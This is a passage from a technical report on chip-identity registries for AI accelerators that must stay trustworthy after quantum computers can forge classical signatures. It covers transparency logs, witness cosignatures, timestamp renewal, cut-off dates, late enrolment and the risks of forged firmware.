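To fit a false entry under an old root, a forger would need to find different data with the same hash. With a 256-bit hash this is infeasible even for a quantum computer. Anyone who knows the root from December 2026 can therefore detect a later change to any entry beneath it.

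A **consistency proof** shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the log held chips 0 to 3 on Monday, when its root was H0123, and all seven chips on Thursday. The proof is the single hash H456, because combining Monday's root with H456 must give Thursday's root. If the operator had deleted chip 2 between those days, the combined hash would not match Thursday's root.

If Monday's log had held only chips 0 to 2, its root would not be a node in Thursday's tree, and the proof would be longer, consisting of H2, H3, H01 and H456. The verifier would rebuild Monday's root from H01 and H2, then Thursday's root from all four hashes. For a log of n entries, a consistency proof never needs more than ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes.

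Neither proof stops the operator from appending the smuggler's statement to the log in 2035 with "December 2026" written in it. A verifier should ignore that date and look for the earliest reliably dated root that covers the statement. The log also preserves any false enrolments that the registrar accepted in 2026, along with the genuine ones.

### Which parts of a log survive

The remaining difficulty is knowing which root the log had in 2026. The log's operator regularly signs a checkpoint containing the log's name, the number of entries and the root hash. Witnesses independent of the operator check that it has only appended entries to the log, then add their own signatures to the checkpoint.

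If those signatures are classical, a forger can eventually build a second tree that includes the false enrolment, sign its root with the operator's and witnesses' keys, and backdate the signatures to 2026. Every hash in the second tree would be correct. A verifier without an older copy of the root could not tell which tree was the original.

A forger can also do damage without getting a false entry accepted. Transparency.dev's *TrustFabric and Post-Quantum*, from the Google team that maintains widely used log software, points out that a forged checkpoint can make an honest log look dishonest, because users can't tell which checkpoint is real. That might be enough for a smuggler whose chip is in the registry, since discredited evidence would help them as much as missing evidence.

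Much existing log software signs with Ed25519, which uses one of the 256-bit curves that Valsorda considers probably broken or weakened. Sigsum, a deliberately minimal log design, allows no other signature algorithm, so it would need a new version before it could hold enrolments safely.

Post-quantum replacements are available. *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, a specification for witness signatures, defines an Ed25519 version and an ML-DSA-44 version and recommends the latter for new deployments. *tlog checkpoint*, a companion specification, recommends ML-DSA-44 for the log's own signature too. The exchange between a log and a witness, as set out in *tlog witness*, works like this:

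1. The operator sends the witness a new checkpoint and a consistency proof.
2. The witness checks the proof against the last checkpoint it recorded for that log.
3. If the proof is valid, the witness signs the log's name, the number of entries, the root and the current time.
4. The operator combines the witness signatures with inclusion proofs, which verifiers can then check offline.

A witness only has to store the latest checkpoint of each log, so running one takes few resources. Its signature on a checkpoint means that, at the stated time, the checkpoint was the largest consistent version of the log that the witness had seen. The ML-DSA version of the signature also allows a witness to set the time to zero and make no claim about when it saw the log in that state. A chip registry should reject such signatures because it needs witnesses mainly to establish dates.

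ML-DSA-44, the weakest standard version of ML-DSA, is easier to justify in a log than in a chip because the operator and witnesses can re-sign an old root with a stronger algorithm. The Transparency.dev team has added ML-DSA to its log software, and its test witnesses return ML-DSA-44 signatures.

A verifier also has to decide how many witnesses to require. Suppose it requires signatures from q of n witnesses. An operator showing two different histories needs 2q signatures, and an honest witness will sign only one history, so at least 2q − n witnesses must be dishonest. With five witnesses and a requirement of three, one dishonest witness is enough. If the verifier requires four, three must be dishonest, but the log can't issue acceptable checkpoints when two witnesses are offline. A false date is harder to obtain than a second history because it needs q dishonest witnesses or q stolen keys.

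### Keeping the date reliable for decades

As with the registrar's certificate, whoever has the private key for a post-quantum witness signature can sign any date. A witness might close in 2030 and sell a server with the key still on it. ML-DSA might also weaken during a chip's life.

Archives that must keep signed documents for 30 years or more already have a procedure for this. Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch (2007), in *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, start with an ordinary timestamp, in which a timestamping authority signs a hash together with the current time. The archive has to renew this timestamp before anything it depends on becomes insecure, and there are two ways to do so:

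- **Timestamp renewal** is for a weakening signature algorithm or an authority whose key is at risk. The archive hashes the old timestamp and gets a new timestamp on the result. It doesn't need to open the archived documents.
- **Hash-tree renewal** is for a weakening hash function. The archive has to hash every document again with a stronger function, together with all the earlier timestamps, and get a timestamp on the new root.

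A chip registry's record might develop like this, with invented dates:

| Year | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Enrolment begins | An authority timestamps the root with P-384 |
| 2027 | P-384 looks doubtful | A second authority timestamps the 2026 timestamp with ML-DSA-87 |
| 2038 | ML-DSA looks doubtful | A third authority timestamps the 2027 timestamp with SLH-DSA |
| 2045 | The hash function looks doubtful | The registry hashes all entries and timestamps again with a new function |

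In 2050, a verifier would check that the newest timestamp is still secure, and that each older one was still secure when its successor covered it. If somebody could already forge P-384 signatures before the 2027 renewal, the 2027 timestamp would prove only that the first P-384 timestamp existed in 2027, and that first timestamp might already have been a forgery.

Renewal has the same unknown deadline as enrolment but is much faster, because one signature on the root covers every chip. A new registry can avoid the first renewal by using a post-quantum timestamp from the start.

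Renewal is more important for records that already have classical signatures, such as old attestation reports. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (2025) examines two ways of preserving them. The keeper can re-sign them with a post-quantum key in a trusted environment, or put them into a hash tree and fix its root. The hash tree suits chips better because it preserves the original signatures for anyone to check, whereas a verifier who sees only a new signature has to trust whoever applied it.

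The record should also include the manufacturer's factory list of chip public keys. A list of ten million P-384 keys, at 96 bytes each, takes up less than 1 GB.

Gondrom and colleagues also recommend keeping at least two evidence records, with different hash functions and with authorities that use different signature algorithms, because an algorithm may fail before people learn of it. The December disclosures make that a realistic concern. Registries wouldn't have to write the software themselves, because *Class ERSEvidenceRecord* in the open-source cryptography library Bouncy Castle supports both kinds of renewal.

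Publishing the root widely gives it a date that doesn't depend on signatures, and a 32-byte root takes only 64 characters to print. Since 1995, the timestamping company Surety has printed a weekly hash in the classified pages of the New York Times. To backdate a document, a forger would have to alter copies of the newspaper in libraries around the world.

A blockchain can serve the same purpose. The order of Bitcoin's blocks depends on hashing work and on the many copies that people keep. A forger who broke Bitcoin's elliptic-curve signatures could steal coins, but would still have to redo the work of all the later blocks to change an old root.

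A printed root is slow to appear and awkward to check by computer, so it works best alongside witnesses. If the registry prints a root every Friday, a Monday enrolment depends on the witnesses' signatures for four days. That gap is small compared with the months or years of uncertainty about the forgery date.

### Who should keep the record

The record could be the manufacturer's database, a registry under a government body, a public log, or a combination in which one body keeps the registry and a log holds a hash of each entry.

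| | Vendor database | Government registry | Public log with witnesses | Registry with a public log of hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can insert false entries? | The vendor, with any date | The government body, with any date | Anyone who gets past the log's admission rules, but only with the current date | The registry body, but only with the current date |
| Who can delete entries? | The vendor | The government body | Nobody without detection, though the operator can shut the log down | Nobody can remove a hash without detection, but the registry body can lose or withhold the details |
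| Who can show different views to different people? | The vendor | The government body | The operator, with enough dishonest witnesses | The log's operator, with enough dishonest witnesses |
| What does it reveal about owners and fleet sizes? | Everything to the vendor, nothing to the public | Everything to the government, nothing to the public | Everything in the entries, to everyone | Details to the registry body, and only the number and timing of entries to the public |

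A vendor database is the easiest to set up, because the manufacturer already has most of the information. It is also the weakest evidence in a dispute, because the manufacturer would be vouching for its own customers' chips. A government registry has a similar problem when the government accuses a foreign company of diverting chips and holds the only record. The manufacturer or government could add timestamps and witnesses to its database, but that would mean building most of a log.

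A fully public log needs a way to keep out junk. Laurie and colleagues let anyone submit a certificate if its chain ends in a root the log accepts. This filter fails on the forgery date, because a forger can then produce acceptable chains for millions of chips that don't exist. Older entries would remain sound, but the log would fill with junk. Its operator should be ready to close it to classical certifications at short notice and continue in a new log that accepts only post-quantum ones.

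Laurie and colleagues also warn that a log can show different people inconsistent versions of itself, so on its own it has to be treated as a trusted third party. Witnesses largely remove that problem, but they don't store the entries, so at least one body outside the operator's control should mirror the data in case the operator disappears.

The combined design seems the best for export control. The registry body examines each enrolment and keeps the details, while the log prevents it from quietly rewriting them. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a small system of this kind, a directory of encryption keys with a single operator. Adding a transparency log, which prevents the operator from secretly inserting malicious keys, took fewer than 500 lines of code. For a chip registry, writing the software would probably be easier than persuading suitable organisations, preferably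 in several countries, to act as witnesses for decades.

The registry body could also use the tree to issue its certificates. In a design called Merkle Tree Certificates, a certificate authority signs the root of a whole batch instead of each certificate separately. *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (Chopra and Rathi, 2026) tests this inside private networks. If the verifier already has the relevant root, a certificate needs about 736 bytes of proof and no signature from the authority. Signing ten million certificates separately with ML-DSA-87 would produce about 46 GB of signatures.

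However, their private networks put the authority, the witnesses and the verifiers under one organisation. Witnesses who work for the body that runs a chip registry would give little protection against that body, so the registry would need to recruit outside witnesses.

### Hiding owners and fleet sizes

Cloud companies treat the size of their fleets as a trade secret, and a public list of enrolments could reveal it even if the entries named no owners. A competitor who saw 20,000 chips enrol from one site in a week could infer that the site had received a delivery. The list would also give forgers a convenient collection of classical public keys to attack.

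The combined design avoids this by publishing a salted hash of each entry. The salt is a random value, typically 32 bytes, that the registry adds before hashing:

**Published value = H(salt ‖ entry)**

To prove that a chip is enrolled, the registry or owner gives the verifier that chip's entry, its salt and an inclusion proof. The verifier learns nothing about the other chips. If entries were hashed without salts, anyone could check a guess at an entry by hashing it. An entry containing only a serial number would be especially easy to guess, because an ordinary computer can hash ten million serial numbers in seconds.

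The most serious drawback of hiding the entries is that the published hash proves nothing if the entry or its salt is lost. An owner who wants a chip to drop out of the registry has a reason to discard them, so the registry and at least one other body should keep copies.

The public can also no longer search for conflicting entries. An owner could enrol one chip under two different keys, perhaps one inside the chip and one in software, and later reveal whichever was more useful. The registrar should notice the duplicate identity, but outsiders can't confirm that it checked. An independent auditor with access to the full entries could repeat the check and publish the result.

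Observers can still see how many hashes arrive and when. The registry can hide both by publishing a fixed number of hashes each day, adding random values to make up any shortfall. A forger can't use these random values to backdate an enrolment, because that would require finding an entry and salt that hash to one of them.

Salted hashes also conceal the new public keys. Daniel Hardman describes KERI, an identity system in which a key holder publishes only a hash of the next key, then reveals the key itself when switching to it. Until then, an attacker with a quantum computer has no public key to work on. A chip's everyday ML-DSA key loses this protection the first time the chip uses it. A spare key could stay hidden for years, although this matters less if the spare is already hash-based.

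### Storage for ten million chips

Ten million entries fit in a tree with 24 levels of pairing, because 2²³ is about 8.4 million and 2²⁴ is about 16.8 million. An inclusion proof therefore needs at most 24 hashes of 32 bytes, or 768 bytes. Doubling the number of chips would add one more hash.

| Contents of each entry | Bytes per chip | Total for 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Salted hash only | 32 | 0.32 GB |
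| ML-DSA-65 public key | 1,952 | 19.5 GB |
| The same, with one ML-DSA-65 and one P-384 signature | 5,357 | 54 GB |
| ML-DSA-87 public key, with one ML-DSA-87 and one P-384 signature | 7,315 | 73 GB |
| The same, with a spare SLH-DSA-256s key and its signature | 37,171 | 372 GB |

These totals leave out certificates. Each chip's own classical certificate might take up 1 KB, which adds 10 GB in total. The registry has to store the manufacturer's higher certificates only once.

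Transparency.dev's *Simplicity through Transparency* warns that large ML-DSA keys and signatures make logs much more expensive to run. This is a serious problem for logs that record every new website certificate or software release, but a chip enrols only once or a few times. Even the largest total in the table fits on an inexpensive drive. Hash-tree renewal, the slower kind, would require reading 73 GB for ML-DSA-87, which takes about two and a half minutes at 500 MB per second. Storage is therefore no reason to choose a smaller key or leave out the spare.

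### What Bitcoin's registries have tried

The closest working parallel is yellowpages, a free registry that the company Project Eleven launched in June 2025 to link existing Bitcoin addresses to post-quantum keys. Bitcoin holders prove ownership with elliptic-curve signatures, and the network has no agreed post-quantum replacement. If somebody later broke the old keys, registered holders would have evidence of an earlier claim.

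Project Eleven's *The quantum threat to stable coins* (2025) describes how Yellowpages links a Bitcoin key to post-quantum keys. The user's computer generates a 24-word phrase and derives two key pairs from it, one for ML-DSA and one for SLH-DSA. The user signs a message with the Bitcoin key and the new keys, then sends the signatures through an ML-KEM encrypted channel to an enclave, a protected area of a cloud server that even the server's operator shouldn't be able to look into. The enclave checks the signatures and produces a proof that the addresses belong together. Yellowpages adds the proof to a public directory.

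The encryption is needed because a Bitcoin signature reveals the public key, which many addresses otherwise hide behind a hash. Yellowpages therefore has to keep the original signatures secret. According to Project Eleven's *Sunsetting signatures and cracking keys*, the user's browser checks the enclave's attestation before sending anything.

Project Eleven's *The Trust Model of yellowpages v1* (2025) is frank about what users have to take on trust:

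- **The enclave.** Users must trust Amazon's Nitro Enclaves to have checked the signatures properly. The company considered zero-knowledge proofs, which would let anyone verify the result without seeing the signatures, but developers couldn't promise an audited version whose secrecy would survive quantum attack.
- **The date.** The enclave's proofs depend on elliptic curves, so they count only if their timestamps precede the day when those curves fail. Amazon doesn't guarantee the enclave's clock, so Project Eleven adds its own timestamp.
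- **Storage.** Project Eleven holds the directory and could delete a proof or lose it in an attack, although users can download their own copies.

The date is the weakest part because, once someone can forge the enclave's proofs, only Project Eleven's timestamp distinguishes old claims from new forgeries. The company, or anyone who took over its systems, could backdate a forgery. Users can fix this for themselves by publishing a hash of their proof on a blockchain. The company also proposed putting the root of a hash tree covering many proofs on the Bitcoin blockchain, but left this out of the first version because of the engineering work required.

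In *A slight change proposed on Committing to quantum resistance*, a post on Bitcoin's developer mailing list, PYM (2026) suggested that owners sign claims linking their addresses to new post-quantum keys. Somebody would collect the claims into hash trees and put only each tree's 32-byte root on the blockchain. At a fixed block number, the network would freeze coins in a common type of address. To spend them, an owner would present the claim, proof that it was included under a root published before the freeze, and a signature from the new key. Coins without a claim would stay frozen until the community agreed on another way to recover them.

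PYM presented this as a small idea and admitted not knowing enough to work out the best scheme. Daniel Buchner replied that it was basically the same as his own recent proposal, which would activate the new keys without necessarily freezing the old ones. Neither of them settled who would store the claims. An owner who lost a claim would be in the same position as a chip registry that lost a salt.

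Chips reveal their public keys to verifiers in ordinary use, so a chip registry can keep the original classical signatures and let later verifiers check them directly. This is an advantage over yellowpages, which needs an enclave to attest to signatures that nobody else may see.

Chips are harder in other respects. A Bitcoin owner registers to avoid losing money, whereas the owner of a diverted chip may prefer that it have no record. PYM's rule of "no claim, no spend" works because everyone on the network can refuse a transaction. An accelerator that isn't enrolled can still train models for anyone who doesn't require enrolment, unless its firmware prevents it.

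Bitcoin can also set one freeze date for all its users, while each chip verifier will choose its own cut-off date. A Bitcoin owner can move the new key to any computer without affecting the claim, because the key itself gives control of the coins. But a chip's new key is evidence about that chip only as long as the key stays inside the chip.

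## Checking an enrolled chip after classical signatures can be forged

Suppose that in 2035 a well-funded attacker can forge any classical signature, and a device on the network identifies itself as chip X. A verifier can still check that identity if chip X enrolled in time and its firmware has not been compromised since.

### The check, step by step

1. **Challenge.** The verifier sends a fresh random number and asks for an attestation under the post-quantum key.
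2. **Signature.** The device returns its identity, its measurements, the random number, its post-quantum public key and a signature over all of them. A valid signature proves only that the device can use the private key matching the public key it sent.
3. **Record.** The verifier gets chip X's entry and salt from the registry and checks the inclusion proof. The entry must contain the same public key, or an earlier key that leads to it through signed replacements.
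4. **Date.** The verifier finds the earliest reliably dated root that covers the entry and confirms that it is older than the cut-off date.
5. **Revocation.** The verifier checks a recent, witnessed copy of the registry's revocation list. It also compares the measurements with the manufacturer's list of expected values, which now needs a post-quantum signature of its own.
6. **Newer claims.** The verifier ignores any later statement about chip X that rests on a classical signature.

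Step 6 applies to revocations as well as enrolments. Otherwise a forger could use the broken classical key to report chip X's new key as lost, then enrol a replacement.

If the registry kept the original enrolment statement, a verifier can also recheck the classical signature on it. This can expose a registrar who admitted chips without proper evidence.

D'Onghia and Lioy recommend running attestation over a protected connection such as TLS to keep the measurements private. The chip should also sign a hash of that connection's keys. Otherwise an attacker in the middle could pass along chip X's genuine answer and then take over the connection.

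### Choosing the cut-off date

The best cut-off date is the forgery date, but the verifier doesn't know it. Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026) face the same problem in *Correctable Enrollment and One-Transaction Seed Proofs for Ethereum's Post-Quantum Migration*, which deals with a blockchain whose accounts depend on elliptic-curve signatures. They assume that nobody can observe the arrival of the first capable quantum computer, so their design has to work even if an attacker holds every exposed account key before the public cut-off.

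If a chip verifier sets the date too early, it rejects genuine chips that enrolled between the cut-off and the forgery date. If it sets the date too late, it accepts forgeries made in between. Let s be the share of a month's enrolments that the verifier expects to be false, a the cost of rejecting a genuine chip, and b the cost of accepting a false one. Accepting that month's entries is the cheaper choice as long as s × b is less than (1 − s) × a, which means:

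**s < a ÷ (a + b)**

Suppose that rejecting a genuine chip costs $500 for an inspection and that accepting a false one does $50,000 of damage. The verifier should then accept entries until it expects about 1% of them to be false. If it thinks one entry in 20 would be false once forgery is possible, it reaches 1% when it puts the chance that forgery is already possible at 20%. At the illustrative monthly risks used earlier, the cut-off would come about 7 months after enrolment starts for P-256 (3% a month) and about 44 months after for P-384 (0.5% a month). A verifier who already puts the chance at 20% for P-256 should accept no P-256 enrolment without other evidence.

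These figures are invented, but they show why a single date for every algorithm would be wasteful. The public evidence about P-256 also suggests setting separate dates. A verifier has to consider the whole certificate chain because, as Valsorda notes, authentication is secure only once no vulnerable anchor remains. A P-384 chip certified by a P-256 authority therefore needs the P-256 date, unless the manufacturer's factory list independently confirms the chip's key. Any date chosen now is provisional. On 3 December, NIST said cryptographers urgently need to re-evaluate their projections in view of what AI can now do.

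In *Protecting Quantum Procrastinators with Lifted Signatures*, Sattath and Wyborski (2023) propose getting a warning of quantum attacks from "quantum canaries", an idea they credit to Justin Drake. These are blockchain bounties for solving puzzles that need a much smaller quantum computer than a real attack would. Claiming the bounty starts a countdown to the cut-off. A group that leaves the bounty unclaimed while it builds a bigger machine risks losing to a competitor both the bounty and whatever it hoped to steal later.

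This reasoning applies better to thieves than to states. A government that wants to forge chip identities may value secrecy more than any affordable bounty. Anthropic and OpenAI also disclosed their discoveries privately. An unclaimed bounty is therefore weak evidence that forgery is impossible, though a claimed one would be a strong reason to set the cut-off date immediately.

Web browsers already apply cut-off dates when they stop trusting a certificate authority. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) describes Chrome's rule for Entrust, an authority that Chrome decided to distrust. Websites with certificates from before the cut-off still work, and those with later certificates trigger a warning page. Chrome dates each certificate by a timestamp signed by a public log. Firefox instead uses the issue date inside the certificate, according to SSLMate's *Entrust Distrust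 More Disruptive Than Intended*. A chip verifier needs Chrome's method, because a forger can write any date inside a certificate.

### When the date turns out to be wrong

If evidence emerges that forgery began earlier than expected, the verifier can move its cut-off date back. *SCT Not After*, a post about Chrome's rule, describes doing this when a certificate authority's compromise is discovered late. The browser sets the date just before the compromise, so older certificates keep working and only the suspect ones fail.

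Suppose a registry enrolled 100,000 chips evenly over 24 months, and verifiers then move the cut-off date six months earlier. They would stop accepting the enrolments of about 25,000 chips, though most of those chips are probably genuine. The registry should suspend these entries rather than delete them, and also suspend any replacement keys that the suspended keys have signed. Browsers can eventually remove a distrusted authority altogether because website certificates expire, but enrolments have to last as long as the chips, so the cut-off rule does too.

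If the cut-off date was too early, the verifier can change it to a later date, but this helps only if the registry kept recording classical enrolments after the original cut-off. The registry should therefore keep recording them and mark them as provisional.

Jin and colleagues include a correction period in the schedule. An Ethereum owner can enrol a new key with an ordinary signature until the cut-off. For a year after that, the owner can override a false enrolment by proving knowledge of the wallet's seed, the secret from which the wallet computes its keys. Nobody can use the enrolled key to shorten that year, since it may belong to an attacker. In an emergency, the network can bring the cut-off forward, but it must lengthen the correction period so that no owner's deadline for correction moves earlier. If nobody enrols a key for an account, it is frozen, but its owner can reclaim it with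 a seed proof at any later time.

A chip registry could copy most of this, with physical inspection in place of the seed proof where necessary. Even after a correction, Ethereum owners don't get back assets an attacker has already moved, and a cloud customer can't recall data already sent to an impostor.

### How common cases come out

| Case | What the verifier finds | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
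| Enrolled in time | Valid signature and an entry from before the cut-off | Accept the device as chip X |
| Enrolled late | Valid signature, but an entry from after the cut-off | Ask for other evidence |
| Never enrolled | No entry | Treat the identity as unproven, even if a classical signature is valid |
| Key lost in a repair | An entry, but no answer under the enrolled key | Use the enrolled spare key if the chip still has it, otherwise inspect |
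| Two devices answer to one identity | Overlapping reports under one key, or two enrolled keys for one chip | Suspend the identity and inspect both devices |
| Chip resold | The same key and entry | Accept the device as chip X and update the owner separately |
| Firmware updated and key changed | The old post-quantum key's signature on the new key | Accept if every replacement is valid, dated and unrevoked |

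Ethereum's validators, the computers that vote on new blocks, can also end up with two registered keys. Jin and colleagues exclude any such validator, regardless of which key was registered first, for the same reason that a chip registrar should suspend both keys. For chips, before the cut-off, this rule would let a forger get a genuine chip suspended but not take over its identity. After the cut-off, the forger's classical claim has no effect.

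A copied key is harder to notice because the record contains only one key. The verifier may see two devices answering at once from different places, but a smuggler can avoid this by switching off the original chip.

A resale doesn't change the key, so the registry needs a separate procedure for recording the new owner. The seller should also give the buyer the entry and salt. If the seller refuses, the buyer has to get them from the registry.

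Replacing a chip's key after a firmware update requires two signatures. The old key signs the new one, and the new key signs to show that the chip holds it. With ML-DSA-87, the public key and two signatures take up 11,846 bytes, so ten updates add about 118 KB to a chip's record. If the chip derives its key from the updated firmware, neither firmware version has access to both keys. The layer beneath the updated firmware can compute the secrets for both, so the manufacturer can have it arrange for both signatures to be made during one boot. Without this step, the chip loses its link to its enrolment.

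### What a successful check is worth

With honest firmware, the check preserves three things:

- **Continuity of identity.** The device answering today holds the key that chip X certified before the cut-off, or a successor to that key.
- **Resistance to remote impersonation.** Someone who has computed chip X's classical private key still can't answer the challenge.
- **A usable count of known chips.** If 93,000 of 100,000 enrolled chips answer in a given month, a regulator knows that 93,000 enrolled identities are still active and which 7,000 are silent. A forger can't inflate the count with invented chips, because they have no entries from before the cut-off.

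The count says nothing about chips that never enrolled, and the 7,000 silent ones could be broken, switched off or smuggled.

Enrolling a new signature key also can't keep past sessions secret, including any recorded in 2026 under classical encryption. Valsorda warns that such recordings may become readable much sooner than expected.

The key also does not show where a chip is or what it is computing. A host in one country can forward a challenge to a chip in another and return the chip's genuine answer, so confirming location still requires a timing check or an inspection. Measurements identify the firmware, but two customers can run very different work on the same firmware.

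### Chips that missed the window

Jin and colleagues prove that checking the classical key alone cannot make a late enrolment secure. The proof compares two cases that differ only in which of two parties is the rightful owner. Both parties hold the same classical key and can send the same messages, so the protocol behaves identically in both cases and must fail in at least one of them with a probability of at least one half. To tell the owner from the forger, a verifier needs something the forger can't compute from the public key.

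For some chips, that could be the device secret. Sattath and Wyborski's "signature lifting" turns a classical key pair into a post-quantum one if deriving the public key from the secret includes a quantum-resistant one-way function. They build on Picnic, a signature scheme in which the signer proves knowledge of a function's input without revealing it.

Suppose a chip derived its classical private key as d = KDF(S) from a deeper secret S, and that its public key is the curve point Q = dG. A late enrolment could work like this:

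1. The chip creates a post-quantum key pair.
2. It publishes d and uses S to make a lifted signature on the new public key and the verifier's challenge.
3. The verifier checks that dG equals chip X's old public key.
4. The verifier checks the lifted signature, which proves that the chip knows an S with KDF(S) = d.

A forger can compute the private key d from the public key Q but can't recover S from d. Publishing d is acceptable only once nobody relies on the classical key. The verifier also needs a factory list of public keys that was fixed before classical signatures could be forged. Otherwise, a forger could invent S, d and Q for a chip that doesn't exist and forge its certificate.

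Lifted signatures are large: Sattath and Wyborski cite 618 KB for Picnic with the hash function SHA-256, and a derivation that calls the hash several times would need a larger signature. Jin and colleagues' seed proof covers a longer derivation, including the curve arithmetic, in about 190 KB. A verifier can check the proof in 38 milliseconds, but generating it on a laptop took a median of 111 seconds and 31 GiB of memory. A security processor has far less memory than that, and it can't have the host generate the proof without revealing the secret.

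Lifting looks more useful for future designs than for today's accelerators. On a typical DICE chip already in service, adding the lifting code to the first layer of firmware would change S₁, the secret the chip has to prove it knows. The H100's identity key is stored in fuses and may not be derived from another secret.

Using a symmetric secret shared with the manufacturer is far simpler. If the manufacturer kept a copy of each chip's secret, the chip can use its secret to compute a message authentication code (MAC), a short keyed checksum, over its new public key and a challenge. The manufacturer checks the MAC and signs the new key with its own post-quantum key. A quantum computer is little help in forging a MAC, but the manufacturer could compute one without the chip, and so could anyone who steals the list of secrets. The manufacturer's own customers may still accept this evidence, though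 a foreign government would have less reason to trust it.

Inspection is the remaining option. An inspector compares the chip's markings with shipping records, disconnects it from any network and watches it create a new key. If one inspector can check 40 chips a day, 30,000 chips would take 750 working days, or 75 for a team of ten. Inspectors also need access to the data centre, which the owner of a diverted chip is unlikely to grant.

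Late recovery is slow even where software can do it. In Jin and colleagues' simulation, moving 4.45 million Ethereum accounts took 29.4 days if all enrolled before the cut-off and 235 days if all recovered afterwards.

### The running cost of post-quantum reports

An enrolled chip has to prove its identity repeatedly. If 10,000 chips report every hour, their ML-DSA-87 signatures add up to 1.1 GB a day. If they report every second, the total is 4 TB a day.

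*AMORT-V1* (Das, Agendia and colleagues, 2026) reduces this overhead for industrial controllers, the small computers that run factory equipment. At the start of each period, a device and a collecting computer use ML-KEM to agree on a symmetric key. The device then protects each report with a MAC instead of a signature. The collector puts the reports in a hash tree and signs only the root at regular checkpoints.

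They measured the collector's cost per report on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer:

| Signature and storage | A checkpoint for every report | A checkpoint for every 4,096 reports |
|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA-65, nothing saved to disk | 306 µs | 3.4 µs |
| ML-DSA-65, log saved to disk | 4,354 µs | 5.0 µs |
| SLH-DSA-128f, log saved to disk | 36,200 µs | 12.2 µs |

With ML-DSA-65, most of the saving comes from writing to disk less often. One safe write took 4.24 milliseconds, more than 16 times as long as a signature.

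However, a dishonest collector can hide a missing report until the next checkpoint. With 4,096 reports per checkpoint, this delays detection by up to 25 minutes if 10,000 chips report hourly, and by up to 41 hours if only 100 do.

A third party also can't tell from a MAC which device wrote a report, since the collector has the same key. Das and colleagues add a second MAC under a key that only the device has. The device releases that key after the checkpoint has fixed the report, and an auditor can trace it back through a chain of hashes to a value the device committed to at the start. Checking a report this way took 2.95 microseconds. Sequence numbers reveal gaps and would expose a copied key if both copies reported. The team tied these numbers to a counter in a TPM to stop a device from reusing old ones after a restart, and this detected the stale state in all 150 rollback trials.

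A registry doesn't need any of this for hourly reports from 10,000 chips. Signing and saving each report separately would keep a Raspberry Pi busy for about 44 seconds of each hour. If every chip reported every second, the same method would need about 44 seconds of work per second. At 10,000 devices, AMORT-V1 took 6.18 microseconds per report, or 62 milliseconds of work per second, and used about 155 bytes per report. To use AMORT-V1, an accelerator would need an ML-KEM key, which its enrolled ML-DSA key could certify.

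Measuring the software can take far longer than signing the result. Hashing a 355 MB controller installation took 392 milliseconds when the files were already in memory and 8.4 seconds when they were not. An accelerator mostly avoids this delay by measuring its firmware at start-up and reusing the hashes, so a newly signed report can contain measurements that are months old.

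## What forged firmware can do to an enrolled key

The enrolled key may still be mathematically secure in 2035, but the chip will start any firmware that carries the manufacturer's classical signature. Someone who can forge that signature can run their own code on the same chip as the key. Reddy warns that malicious firmware would undermine "all other security properties" of a cryptographic module. That is true if the firmware can read the key, but too pessimistic if the chip computes the key from a hash of its firmware, although that design also has limits.

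### The argument, step by step

1. The boot ROM starts any firmware with a valid signature from the manufacturer's firmware signing key, and that signature is classical.
2. An attacker who can break the algorithm computes the private key once. Every chip that trusts the key then accepts the attacker's firmware.
3. The attacker loads this firmware onto an enrolled chip.
4. The firmware reads the enrolled key, or makes the chip sign with it.
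5. A valid signature from the enrolled key therefore no longer shows that chip X is answering, or that it is running the firmware it reports.

Step 1 holds for most chips in service. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* guide for BlueField, its family of processors for network cards, describes a typical check. The ROM reads a public key from outside the chip, compares the key's hash with a value in the fuses, and uses the key to check the firmware. A forger can get the public key even though the fuses store only its hash, because the full key has to accompany the firmware. The H100's driver likewise sends the public key with the firmware image.

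Step 1 fails if the ROM also requires a post-quantum signature, or if nobody can yet break the classical algorithm used to sign the firmware. The date when forgery becomes possible therefore depends on that algorithm. If Valsorda is right that RSA will outlast the 256-bit curves, chips that verify firmware with P-256 will be exposed sooner than those that use RSA.

Step 2 makes the firmware signing key a better target than any device identity key, because an attacker who has it can compromise a whole product line. AMD disclosed a flaw of similar scale in February 2025. A faulty signature check let an attacker with administrator rights load malicious microcode, the lowest-level code in a processor. The flaw affected five generations of server processors, from Naples to Turin, and could defeat the protection of customers' encrypted virtual machines. AMD issued an update, and customers can confirm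 from the attestation report that a machine has it. A forged signature would be harder to deal with because even a correctly working check would accept it.

Some chips trust several keys. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* guide for Jetson, its line of small embedded computers, says the Thor series accepts firmware signed with any of 16 keys, the first 15 of which can be revoked. This is a good defence against theft of one key. But if all 16 keys use the same algorithm and it breaks, the attacker has to repeat the computation at most 15 times, and the manufacturer can never revoke the last key.

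Step 3 requires access to the chip, though not necessarily physical access. On an H100, an attacker who controls the host computer can send the chip new firmware, and Gu and colleagues include such attackers in their threat model. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) assumes the same for AMD's processors, where an attacker can change the stored firmware through the server's management controller. An honest operator with a well-defended data centre may prevent such access for years. The attacker also has to produce working firmware for a processor with little public documentation, although altering a genuine release is much easier than writing a new one.

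Step 4 depends on how the chip protects the key, and on which layers of firmware the attacker can replace.

### Copying, misusing and destroying the key

**Copying** the key lets the attacker impersonate chip X from any computer. *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019) reports that altered firmware read classical private endorsement keys out of three AMD server processors, and that signatures made with those keys passed verification against AMD's certificates.

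A copied key would defeat a timing check on the chip's location. A smuggler could leave the copied key on a cheap computer in the approved data centre and ship the accelerator elsewhere. If 5,000 of 100,000 registered chips were moved this way, the monthly count of answering chips would not fall.

In **misuse in place**, the key stays in the chip, but the attacker decides what it signs. The forged firmware can put the hash of the latest genuine release in its report, and every value will pass the verifier's checks.

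Forged firmware can also sign a replacement key, as a chip does after an update. If that key is on the attacker's laptop, the attacker can impersonate chip X without ever having read its original key.

**Destruction** of an enrolled key leaves the chip unable to prove its identity with that key. Firmware can erase a stored key, and if it can write to the fuses, it may also be able to ruin the device secret. An owner could destroy a chip physically, but forged firmware would let an intruder do the same damage across an entire data centre overnight. After the forgery date for the chips' identity keys, their classical signatures couldn't support a second enrolment.

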